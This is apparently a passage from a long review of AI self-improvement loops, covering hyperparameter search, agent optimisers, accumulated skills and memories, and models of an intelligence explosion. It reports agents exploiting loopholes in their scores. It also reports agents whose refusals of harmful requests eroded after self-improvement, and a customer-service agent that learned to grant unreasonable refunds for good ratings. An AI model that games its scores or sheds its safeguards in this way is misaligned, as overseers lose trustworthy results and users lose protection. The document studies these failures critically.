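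The best method, Centaur, combines both approaches. CMA-ES proposes every candidate, but on 30% of the trials a language model receives the state of the search and may replace the proposal. In one case, CMA-ES suggested batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the model changed them to 64 and 131,072, which suit the hardware better. In the one search that the researchers examined closely, the model chose the settings for 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to succeed than those of CMA-ES. When Qwen3.5-27B was given 80% of the trials, the average score was 0.9902, hardly better than the starting point.

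Language models look stronger when there is time for only a few trials. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) tested one on *neural operators*, networks that learn to approximate the solutions of physical equations. The language model found better settings than TPE in five of six comparisons, despite having 20 trials to TPE's 25. TPE's median error was about 1.9 times the language model's in one test condition and 2.5 times in the other. But 25 trials give TPE little to learn from, compared with the roughly 317 it had in the 24-hour searches on Karpathy's task, and its results might have kept improving with more.

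Prior knowledge also helps when the choices differ in kind. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, had Claude and Gemini agents design networks that recognise collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments, their best network had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks collisions above other clips) of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The most important choice was which existing network should process the images, and the 100 best designs all used one trained on video. Someone who knows the field might guess that immediately, while random search would find it only by chance. However, Li was testing his own software, and the paper also gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign, which is hard to reconcile with 0.985 after 50 experiments.

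Two studies of larger training runs also favour agents. *LLMZero* (2026), which tunes reinforcement learning for language models, beat random search, grid search and a practitioner's settings on all four of its tasks. But it could change the settings during training, while the alternatives kept them fixed, which may explain part of its advantage.

*ATTUNE* (2026) tries to make training process more tokens per second without changing what the model learns. On the large language model GLM-4.5, its gain was more than four times that of random search, the best alternative. OptiCo, another system of language-model agents, gained nothing on GLM-4.5, so using a language model does not guarantee a good search. Each method had only three attempts. If ATTUNE and a rival were equally good, all three of ATTUNE's attempts would still beat all three of the rival's by chance one time in 20. The evidence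 that ATTUNE is better than random search on GLM-4.5 was weaker than such a result would provide.

According to the news aggregator backlist's summary, *NanoGPT-Bench* tests agents against months of human work on AI training. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made. They mostly tuned hyperparameters, even though they could write any code.

### Can the agent learn to do better research?

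*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) proposes training the agent in autoresearch as well as the small model. After each experiment, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights to make edits like the successful ones more likely. The system also fits a curve to the loss every 30 seconds and stops a run that looks unlikely to beat the record.

Both additions are sensible. If the training worked, the agent would learn which kinds of edit tend to pay off, and a loop that improves its own proposer would come closer to recursive self-improvement than Karpathy's does. The paper reports these results after one night:

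| Method | Bits per byte | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | 2.847 | 1 |
| Random search | 2.791 | 93 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 2.734 | 88 |
| AutoResearch-RL | 2.681 | 101 |

The table doesn't show that training the agent helped. AutoResearch-RL started from Claude Sonnet 4, while the untrained agent used GPT-4o, so the difference could come from the choice of model. The table has no error bars. The paper also reports fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has not released.

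The scores are also strangely high. Karpathy's starting file reaches about 0.99 bits per byte in a five-minute run, while the baseline here scores almost three times that, and a week of search only lowered it to 2.608. The two setups use different vocabularies and text lengths, but bits per byte should correct for the difference in vocabulary, and such a large gap suggests a very poor baseline.

The claims about early stopping are also inconsistent. Jain and colleagues say that it allows 35% more experiments per hour, but their own formula and inputs give 52%, and the table shows only 9% more experiments than random search. In the abstract, they report about 300 overnight experiments instead of 101.

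AutoResearch-RL also offers a proof that the search will converge on the best score it can reach. The proof assumes that every experiment has at least some fixed chance of improving on the record, which is in doubt when a loop stalls. The same theorem would hold for random search that kept its best result, if it met this condition. AutoResearch-RL is best read as a design that still needs a proper test.

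### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind has used a similar loop on code that trains its commercial models. In AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, Gemini models write variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the models build on the best ones to write more. Google used it to look for a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the work of training. It reported that the affected code ran 23% faster on average and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that this code took up only about 5% of training time, so even a large improvement to it could save little overall. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention routine by about 32%.

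One per cent of a frontier training run is still a lot of computing. The result also has an advantage over most of the academic ones, because Google measured the benefit in the system it wanted to improve. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to speed up the training of a Gemini model, although the saving doesn't by itself make the next one a better programmer.

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code for training a small language model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Most of that increase presumably reflects better base models, since each test used a new model. The figure also depends heavily on the starting code. Nobody could make well-optimised code 52 times faster, and in nanochat, which Karpathy had already tuned, 20 improvements together cut training time by 11%. The result therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can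 train its own models 52 times as fast.

Both companies reported these figures about their own systems. Outsiders can inspect and rerun Karpathy's improved training code, but they can't repeat a Gemini training run.

### When there is no single score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave agents the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors, who knew the problems well, then graded the results.

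The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. Still, the agents evidently had most of the skills that autoresearch needs, but these weren't enough for them to make much progress on the questions.

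In autoresearch, an agent can make progress even if 34 of every 35 changes it tries fail, because each test takes five minutes and the score shows whether the change helped. If each attempt took six days, 700 attempts in a row would take more than 11 years. An agent working on an open question therefore has to choose well among ideas before testing them, and judge for itself whether a result is interesting and answers the question.

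Karpathy argues that agents can optimise any measure that is reasonably quick to evaluate or has a stand-in that takes less compute, such as the score of a smaller network. The stand-in has to be reliable, because the loop uses it to make hundreds of decisions that nobody checks. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) studies this problem in a program that identifies which verses of the Quran someone has recited. The agents' only feedback is an imperfect score, and the study compares how readily Claude Code and Codex exploit its loopholes.

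Even an honestly measured score can become less reliable with repeated use, and one user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation text. His test on a larger model partly answers this, because a recipe that had only adapted to the small model's validation text would probably not have saved 11% on the larger model.

No comparable stand-in exists yet for the quality of a research idea. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders partly because ordinary peer review is overstretched and often inconsistent, but a loop could hardly get 700 verdicts from those authors. Karpathy doesn't expect the recent gains in coding to carry over smoothly to work that is hard to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

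## Do later improvements build on earlier ones?

Karpathy's second round of changes began with the training recipe from the first and reduced the training time again. Both rounds had the same goal, so the later changes were unlikely to undo the earlier ones. Agents in everyday use, however, keep getting new kinds of task, and a change that helps with those can make the agent worse at something it already did well.

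### Two rounds on a growing set of tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether an optimiser that has improved an agent once can improve it again on new tasks without losing the earlier gains. They use "compound" to mean that gains accumulate, not that they accelerate. The researchers all work for RELAI, which developed one of the three optimisers they compared.

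Each optimiser started with its own copy of an agent that ran on GPT-5.5. GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt. Meta Harness used a coding agent to edit the control code. RELAI-VCL, the company's own method, could change the prompt, control code, tools, memory and skills. It rejected any candidate that did worse on tasks the agent could already solve.

In the first round, each optimiser had 200 trial runs to improve its agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench. The researchers then added 10 new hard tasks and tested the agents on all 22 before any further changes. In the second round, each optimiser had another 200 runs to improve its agent on the full set.

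| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | 10 new tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

The figures for the new tasks alone can be calculated from the columns on either side. They contradict the paper's statement that only RELAI-VCL transferred positively to new tasks, since Meta Harness's agent did slightly better on them.

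GEPA's agent scored below the original agent on the new tasks, probably because of the text GEPA had added to its prompt. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and the added lines were lessons about particular tasks. In the second round it grew to 195 lines, and the score on all 22 tasks rose by 18 points.

Meta Harness had made general repairs that are useful on almost any task, such as better detection of when a command has finished. In the second round it added a step that shortens long terminal output, and the score fell by 9 points. Wang and colleagues report that every candidate in that round did worse than the existing agent. A loop that keeps its baseline when every candidate is worse should not lose points, so either the accept rule accepted a worse version or the final test score was low by chance.

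Chance could explain much of the difference between these scores. Each agent attempted each of the 22 tasks only twice, for a total of 44 attempts, so two equally good agents could easily score 10 points apart. RELAI-VCL went from 32 successes to 34 in the second round and finished two ahead of GEPA. The last column also covers only tasks that were used during optimisation.

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compounded only when the optimiser rejected regressions during the search. This is plausible, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of rejecting regressions, because RELAI-VCL could also change more of the harness than the methods it was compared with. A better test would run the same optimiser with and without regression rejection.

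### What counts as a lasting capability

A rising score doesn't show what an agent has learned. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, argue that researchers usually infer progress from three signs: the agent stores more notes, skills or code, its behaviour changes when it uses them, and its score rises. They propose a stricter standard with five conditions:

1. The agent stores something and uses it in later decisions.
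2. Its actions change by more than chance would explain.
3. The new actions are better, not merely different or less often against the rules.
4. No other part of the agent cancels the benefit in practice.
5. Later versions keep the benefit and add to it.

An agent that meets the first four conditions has formed a capability, and the fifth concerns whether later changes build on it.

The researchers checked these conditions using Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, because a program could judge every decision. Three systems learned to play it with the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reflexion wrote notes on its past games, Voyager wrote small programs called skills, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent with an archive, rewrote a playing strategy. All three showed the usual signs of progress, but each failed a different condition.

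With Reflexion's notes, the share of good moves in 1,756 test positions rose from 8.0% to as much as 10.3%. This share is the product of two others:

P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move, given that it is legal)

Without notes, these were 49.8% and 16.0%, because the model placed about half of its stones on occupied points. With the most successful set of notes, they were 83.5% and 12.3%. The notes helped the model avoid illegal moves but not choose better among the legal ones. For the two sets of notes that Ban and colleagues checked, the model did slightly worse even in positions where it had moved legally both with and without them, so the drop was probably not just because the extra legal moves came in harder positions. Making fewer illegal moves is still useful for finishing a game, so the third condition partly reflects a choice about what the ability should be.

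Voyager's agent learned to build a row of four stones with both ends open, which normally guarantees a win. It did this in all 20 games against the strongest opponent but lost every game. Whenever both players could win on the next move, its control script checked for threats first, blocked one of the opponent's winning points, and never reached the code for completing its own row. Each piece of code was reasonable by itself, but the pieces interacted harmfully. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 independent losses.

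The Darwin Gödel Machine is the most relevant case for accumulation, because it produced a line of versions:

| Version | Games won out of 20 | Test positions with a good move | Positions gained and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 48.7% | |
| 3 | 19 | 70.5% | +522, −139 (since the original) |
| 5 | 9 | 64.6% | 0, −103 |
| 6 | 0 | 63.0% | 0, −29 |
| 7 | 0 | 63.0% | +1, 0 |

Version 3 met the first four conditions. Versions 5 and 6 added nothing in the test positions and lost some of what version 3 could do. Yet the score that guided the search rose from 150.4 for the first version to 312.6 for the seventh, so that score alone would have suggested steady progress.

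The original strategy had already won all 20 games, so version 3's better choice of moves brought no extra wins against this opponent. The researchers also let the agent decide which versions to keep and build on, whereas the original Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed formula. Ban and colleagues studied one game and one base model, and they don't know whether repeated runs would fail in the same places. Their examples show that the three usual signs can appear without a lasting capability, but not how often that happens.

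### Learning, keeping and revising

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) test many more learning sequences using EvoPathBench, a benchmark built on simulated trading. They give an agent five episodes to learn from. Before the first episode and after each one, they test a copy of the agent, with its memories or skills frozen, on episodes it has never seen. Some sequences repeat one type of market. Others switch to unrelated types after two episodes, to see whether the agent forgets, and others reverse the rule the agent has just learned.

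Gains under familiar conditions often failed to carry over to new ones. SkillOpt, a method that revises written skills, raised the score by 0.76 on episodes similar to those it had learned from, but lowered it by 0.27 when the information or the opponents changed. SkillBoost did best in both cases, with gains of 1.60 and 0.54. Lin and colleagues developed SkillBoost, so like RELAI they were testing their own method against others.

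Forgetting varied from case to case. After learning three unrelated types of market, SkillOpt's agents did worse on the original type in 21% of cases. Agents that had learned nothing did worse slightly more often, in 24% of cases, because their scores varied between tests. But when SkillOpt's agents got worse, they lost 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the agents without learning. A developer who runs a loop once can't rely on the average result, because that run may be one of the bad ones.

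No method reliably revised a rule after the market reversed. This is also a problem for accumulating improvements, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned will keep what is no longer true.

The loops also failed to make full use of the updates they generated. When an updater proposed four candidates at a time instead of one, the best candidate scored 0.50 higher on unseen episodes, but the gap between it and the candidate the loop chose also widened by 0.16. The finished agents did 1.46 points worse under changed conditions. With more candidates, a loop has more chances to pick one that scored well by luck, as the winner's curse predicts.

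Lin and colleagues conclude that choosing updates is now a bigger problem than generating them, much as the Resolution Hypothesis holds. But their figures, like Hu and Tang's results, suggest that both need work. When the loop accepted candidates without safeguards, only 9.3% of the accepted updates improved results on unseen episodes, so most of the candidates were probably of little use.

### When early lessons do harm

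A change that a loop accepts early affects everything it tries later, so the order of the tasks can matter as much as the method. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two methods that give web-browsing agents a written memory, running each experiment three times with GPT-5-mini as the base model. Adding a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, the newer method. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, but a memory can plausibly amplify chance, because a lucky or unlucky early result changes what the agent writes down and later uses.

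When the WebArena benchmark's tasks were in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.23). It lowered the success rate by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks. The usual order, unlike the order of real users' requests, happens to put many easy tasks first, so the agent collects sound lessons before it reaches the hard ones.

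Ye and colleagues read the memories and found advice that sounded sensible but couldn't work. Many memories included instructions to use a site's programming interface, though the agent had only a browser, because the model writing them had no information about this limit. Giving that model a clearer description of the environment, more feedback and the marking criteria recovered 31% of the loss. The researchers had already given it the true result of every task, which a deployed agent often wouldn't have, so memories in ordinary use may well be worse.

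Bad lessons can also produce more bad lessons. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write new skills after each of five rounds on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks. In one version, every skill went straight into the agent's instructions. In the other, each skill first had to pass a format check, a comparison of results with and without it on 14 held-out tasks, and a review by a language model. A further test kept only skills that improved results in combination.

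| Round | Success, all skills | Number of skills | Success, checked skills | Number of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The agent scored 46% with only three hand-written skills, so by the fifth round the agent with every skill had lost most of its gains. Removing the eight skills that seemed to have caused the damage recovered about 2 points. These skills had also influenced what the agent wrote later. For example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control program, had led to two more faulty skills in the next round. Removing the eight skills and everything written under their influence recovered 6.7 points, only about half of the loss.

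The damage that Shang and colleagues call irreversible is permanent only if the loop keeps nothing but its latest collection. A loop that had saved the collection from the third round could have gone back to it and its 62%. Some of the harm may also come from the number of skills, not just from building on bad ones, since deleting eight still leaves 171 in the instructions.

The evidence for the decline is also weaker than it looks in the table. The agent was tested on the same 50 tasks that it had written the skills from, and the uncertainty around each score spans about 30 points. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the agent's success rate was 57.5% with hand-written skills, 65.5% with the full collection of 179 skills, and 69.0% with the 37 checked skills. So despite the supposed decline, the full collection still clearly helped on these tasks, and the agent solved only seven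 fewer of them than it did with the checked skills.

The checks seem worth having. The final score was 72% with both checks, 62% without the comparison on held-out tasks, and 64% without the test of combinations. These differences are as uncertain as the other scores on these 50 tasks, but both are in the expected direction.

### Behaviour that the score leaves out

These losses all appeared in the abilities the researchers were measuring, but an agent can also lose behaviour unrelated to its task score, such as refusing harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusals before and after several kinds of self-improvement. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and summarised what it had learned. With the summaries added to its instructions, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down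 from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused still failed.

Improving an agent's workflow had a similar effect. A program called AFlow optimised a workflow for short coding exercises. In the resulting workflow, the agent made three separate attempts and a final step combined them into one answer. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to favour the more detailed answer, and a refusal contains very little detail. If the three attempts were independent and the final step discarded a refusal whenever it had an alternative, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a step that is sensible for coding could remove most refusals.

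The change can also be sudden. One simulated customer-service agent behaved acceptably for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

Studies from 2026 found similar losses in newer systems. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven base models memories from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three safety tests, by 2 to 14 percentage points. The length of the added text doesn't explain the increases. In one test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without memories and 51% with them, but only 38% when the researchers instead added the same amount of text to its general instructions.

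This is probably because memories of successful work describe how to get things done and almost never when to stop. But part of the increase is greater competence. In some of the cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, the memories had only helped the agent format its actions correctly, so it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the damage, but they also made the agents refuse harmless ones.

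Training the weights has the same risk. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates in three families of models fell by about 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%, over 500 steps of unconstrained self-training. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that when the tasks an agent learns from include harmful ones, methods that make the agent more useful often make it more harmful too. An agent can also raise its score without solving the intended problem, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments.

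Later attempts to restore refusals only partly worked. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's final step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

### Regression tests as a condition for acceptance

Software engineers use *regression tests* to check that a new version of a program still does what the old one did. A self-improving loop can make them part of its accept rule. A candidate c then replaces the baseline b only if

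S(c) > S(b), and Sᵢ(c) ≥ Sᵢ(r) − δᵢ for every protected ability i

Here S is the score the loop is trying to raise, Sᵢ is the score on a protected ability, r is an earlier version used as the reference, and δᵢ is the loss the developers will tolerate. A better score on the main task can't compensate for too large a loss on a protected ability.

In EvoPathBench, Lin and colleagues ran the same skill updater with and without a requirement that each update improve results and avoid regressions, a comparison the RELAI study lacked. The checks cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. With or without them, the loop's own tests agreed with results on unseen episodes about 56% of the time, so the checks helped mainly by making the loop accept fewer updates. Agents built with the checks still scored 1.42 points higher under changed conditions and forgot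 less. These results support RELAI's idea more directly than the RELAI study does, but the experiment combined two checks, and the published differences have no error bars.

The tolerance δ is hard to set. If it is zero, noise will block good changes. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each protected task, and a candidate leaves those chances unchanged. With 20 tasks, the candidate will pass all of them only 36% of the time, and with 50, only 8%. A positive tolerance solves this but allows slow decline. If every new version may score one point below the last, 30 accepted changes could remove 30 points without breaking the rule. The reference r should therefore be a fixed version or the best one so far, not the latest. In Gomoku, a comparison with version 3 would have revealed the losses in versions 5 and 6, and a game test against the original would have shown that the agent had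 stopped winning.

The cost grows with success. If a loop adds one ability in every round, tests each with n runs and considers m candidates per round, the tests for R rounds take

m × n × R(R + 1) / 2

runs. With four candidates and ten runs per ability, 10 rounds take 2,200 runs and 100 rounds take 202,000, about 92 times as many. In the RELAI study, the budget of 200 runs would have paid for about eight complete checks of the first 12 tasks, with two attempts at each, but only four checks of all 22. Each new ability also adds another chance of a false alarm, so keeping the overall error rate constant requires still more runs per test.

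Checking every skill separately also takes many runs. Shang and colleagues say their comparison on held-out tasks needs no calls to a language model, but the agent has to run its model to attempt the tasks. Their unchecked loop wrote about 35 skills per round. If a checked loop wrote as many and most of them reached this comparison, trying each skill once on the 14 tasks would take nearly 500 runs, compared with 150 for the learning round. Developers can save runs by starting with the tests that a change is most likely to affect and rejecting a candidate as soon as it clearly fails.

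A test that protects an earlier improvement can also block a necessary correction if the rule it was based on has changed, so someone has to remove outdated tests as well as add new ones. Versions that fail a test can still go into an archive for further search.

Regression tests protect only what they measure. If they reuse the tasks the loop has practised on, a prompt full of lessons about those tasks, like GEPA's, can pass them without preserving any general skill. A suite of only coding tasks would not have detected that Qwen's coding agent had stopped refusing almost half of the harmful requests. To protect refusals, the developers would need to test both harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious, since an agent that refuses everything would pass a test of harmful requests alone.

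## Could the gains speed up further gains?

A loop that never loses an earlier gain can still slow down, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Goertzel hopes that a better hive will also be better at finding its next improvement. Progress can speed up only if that ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### Faster research against harder problems

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, imagine that AI systems take over all AI research while the number of computer chips stays the same. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. In the simplest model of this feedback, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software performance doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software performance here means how much AI work a given set of chips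 can do.

If S is software performance and R is the total research so far, then S grows in proportion to Rʳ. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the researchers are AI software too, and after each doubling they work twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

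With r at 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last but takes only 0.89 times as long. With r at 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the difference soon becomes very large:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
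| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 9.2 years. That can't happen, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. The model assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling software performance doubles research speed, and that every improvement takes effect immediately. It also assumes that r never changes and that software can improve without limit.

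When progress is steady, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both have been tripling every year, which puts r at about 1, the borderline. But the paper lists estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples every year, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. Uncertainty about research effort widens the range further.

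Eth and Davidson think the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extend the model with an initial jump in speed and a limit on how good software can get. According to that paper's summary, both works rely heavily on estimates from the same 2024 study, so they are not independent evidence about r.

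### When testing takes most of the time

Suppose a loop takes one minute to propose a change and five minutes to test it. A proposer that needed no time at all would shorten the cycle from six minutes to five, making the loop only 1.2 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If a task spends a share p of its time on one step, and that step becomes s times as fast, the whole task speeds up by

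1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 1/6, and however large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1.2.

Anthropic has run into the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

In the simple feedback model, a bottleneck like this can turn acceleration into a slowdown. Even if r is 1.2, research has to become at least 78% faster with each doubling of software performance, or the next doubling will take longer than the last.

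A proposer can also help by choosing better experiments. In Karpathy's two-day run, about one change in 35 was an improvement. If one in seven had been, the loop would have found improvements five times as fast without running tests any faster. Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

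Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the tests themselves could also speed up. This works only if the experiments stay the same size. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models will need larger experiments, and the architecture searches show that small tests can be misleading.

A laboratory can also run many tests at once. Suppose one change in 35 helps and the loop keeps at most one change per round. Testing ten changes in parallel would make the loop about 8.8 times as fast. Testing 100 would make it only about 33 times as fast and would require 100 times as many processors. Several of the 100 changes would often succeed in the same round, but the loop would keep only one because they might not work together. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, in a July 2026 report cited by *Recursive Criticality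 of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that such limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI has taken over research.

### Can more thinking replace more computing?

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers but no extra chips might still do well if careful thought can replace many of the experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A common formula for research effort, with equal weights on labour L and experimental computing E, is

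effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. If L and E both start at 1 and AI then provides 100 times as much labour with the same computing, the results are very different:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed |
|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces experiments easily) | 30 times as fast |
| 1 | 10 times as fast |
| 0.5 (labour replaces experiments poorly) | 2 times as fast |

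In the last case, not even an unlimited number of AI researchers could more than double the speed.

Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the economists who worked with Cunningham, tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but got inconclusive results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams more labour or more computing and compare their progress. Laboratories could also ask their research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be less reliable but would take almost no resources to collect.

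An episode at OpenAI suggests that experimental computing is already scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the computing assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. The episode doesn't show how well extra labour could have replaced those experiments.

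Training takes time as well as chips. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, the thirteenth doubling would take three months. A laboratory that needs three months to train a new model couldn't build each improvement into its AI researchers fast enough to keep that pace. Harness changes avoid the wait but don't improve the base model. Eth and Davidson examine both training time and the computing power experiments need, and conclude that there are possible workarounds.

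### Running out of improvements

Some parts of a system have little room left to improve. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a low-level routine running at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Improving only one part of training also has limited value. If two steps each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which AI rapidly improves what it is good at until the other parts limit further gains.

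*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples within its reach, but more time doesn't let it reach any higher.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test on the NanoGPT speedrun contest. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% of extra speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, with most of that time going into ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve the record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000.

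The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Beyond that point, additional spending brought more progress from people than from agents. The task was difficult because contributors had already set 77 records, and the published curve for the agents comes from a single run. Still, the curve agrees with results from loops with a fixed base model, such as *MetaRSI / RSI2*, which also levelled off.

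A levelling-off like this shows the limit of one model on one task. A laboratory can install a stronger base model every few months, and the new model may find improvements the old one couldn't. The loop as a whole would accelerate only if the improvements found by the old model helped produce the stronger one sooner.

### Do many small changes drive progress?

Stepwise loops mostly find small changes. If AI has historically advanced through a few big discoveries, such loops might run perfectly and still miss most of the important improvements.

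Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms had made language-model training about 20,000 times as efficient over nine years. They estimated that the Transformer made it about seven times as efficient. Because gains multiply, five changes of that size would account for nearly the whole improvement, so the Transformer contributed about 20% of it, or nearly two years of normal progress. Much of the rest could have come from other changes, including small ones.

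Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different conclusion after they trained models of several sizes with older and newer methods. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them. An LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient than a Transformer at reaching a fairly high loss, and 29 times less efficient at reaching a lower loss, which takes a larger training run. With the amount of computing typical in 2017, they estimate a gap of about 77 times, which is 44% of a 20,000-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, the choice of optimiser and later refinements to the Transformer gave about the same benefit at every size.

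Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute most of the measured gain in efficiency to a few changes whose value grows with scale. A loop that tests only small models could still have noticed that the Transformer was better, since a factor of eight is hard to miss, but it would have badly underestimated its advantage at large scale. It would also have needed a proposer that could suggest the design.

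The finding also weakens the feedback model. If the best improvements pay off only in larger training runs, better software can't keep raising performance on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A above 10 doesn't increase C further unless T also increases.

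They accept the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues but question what it means for the future. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more computing power every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, and rapid progress might still be possible.

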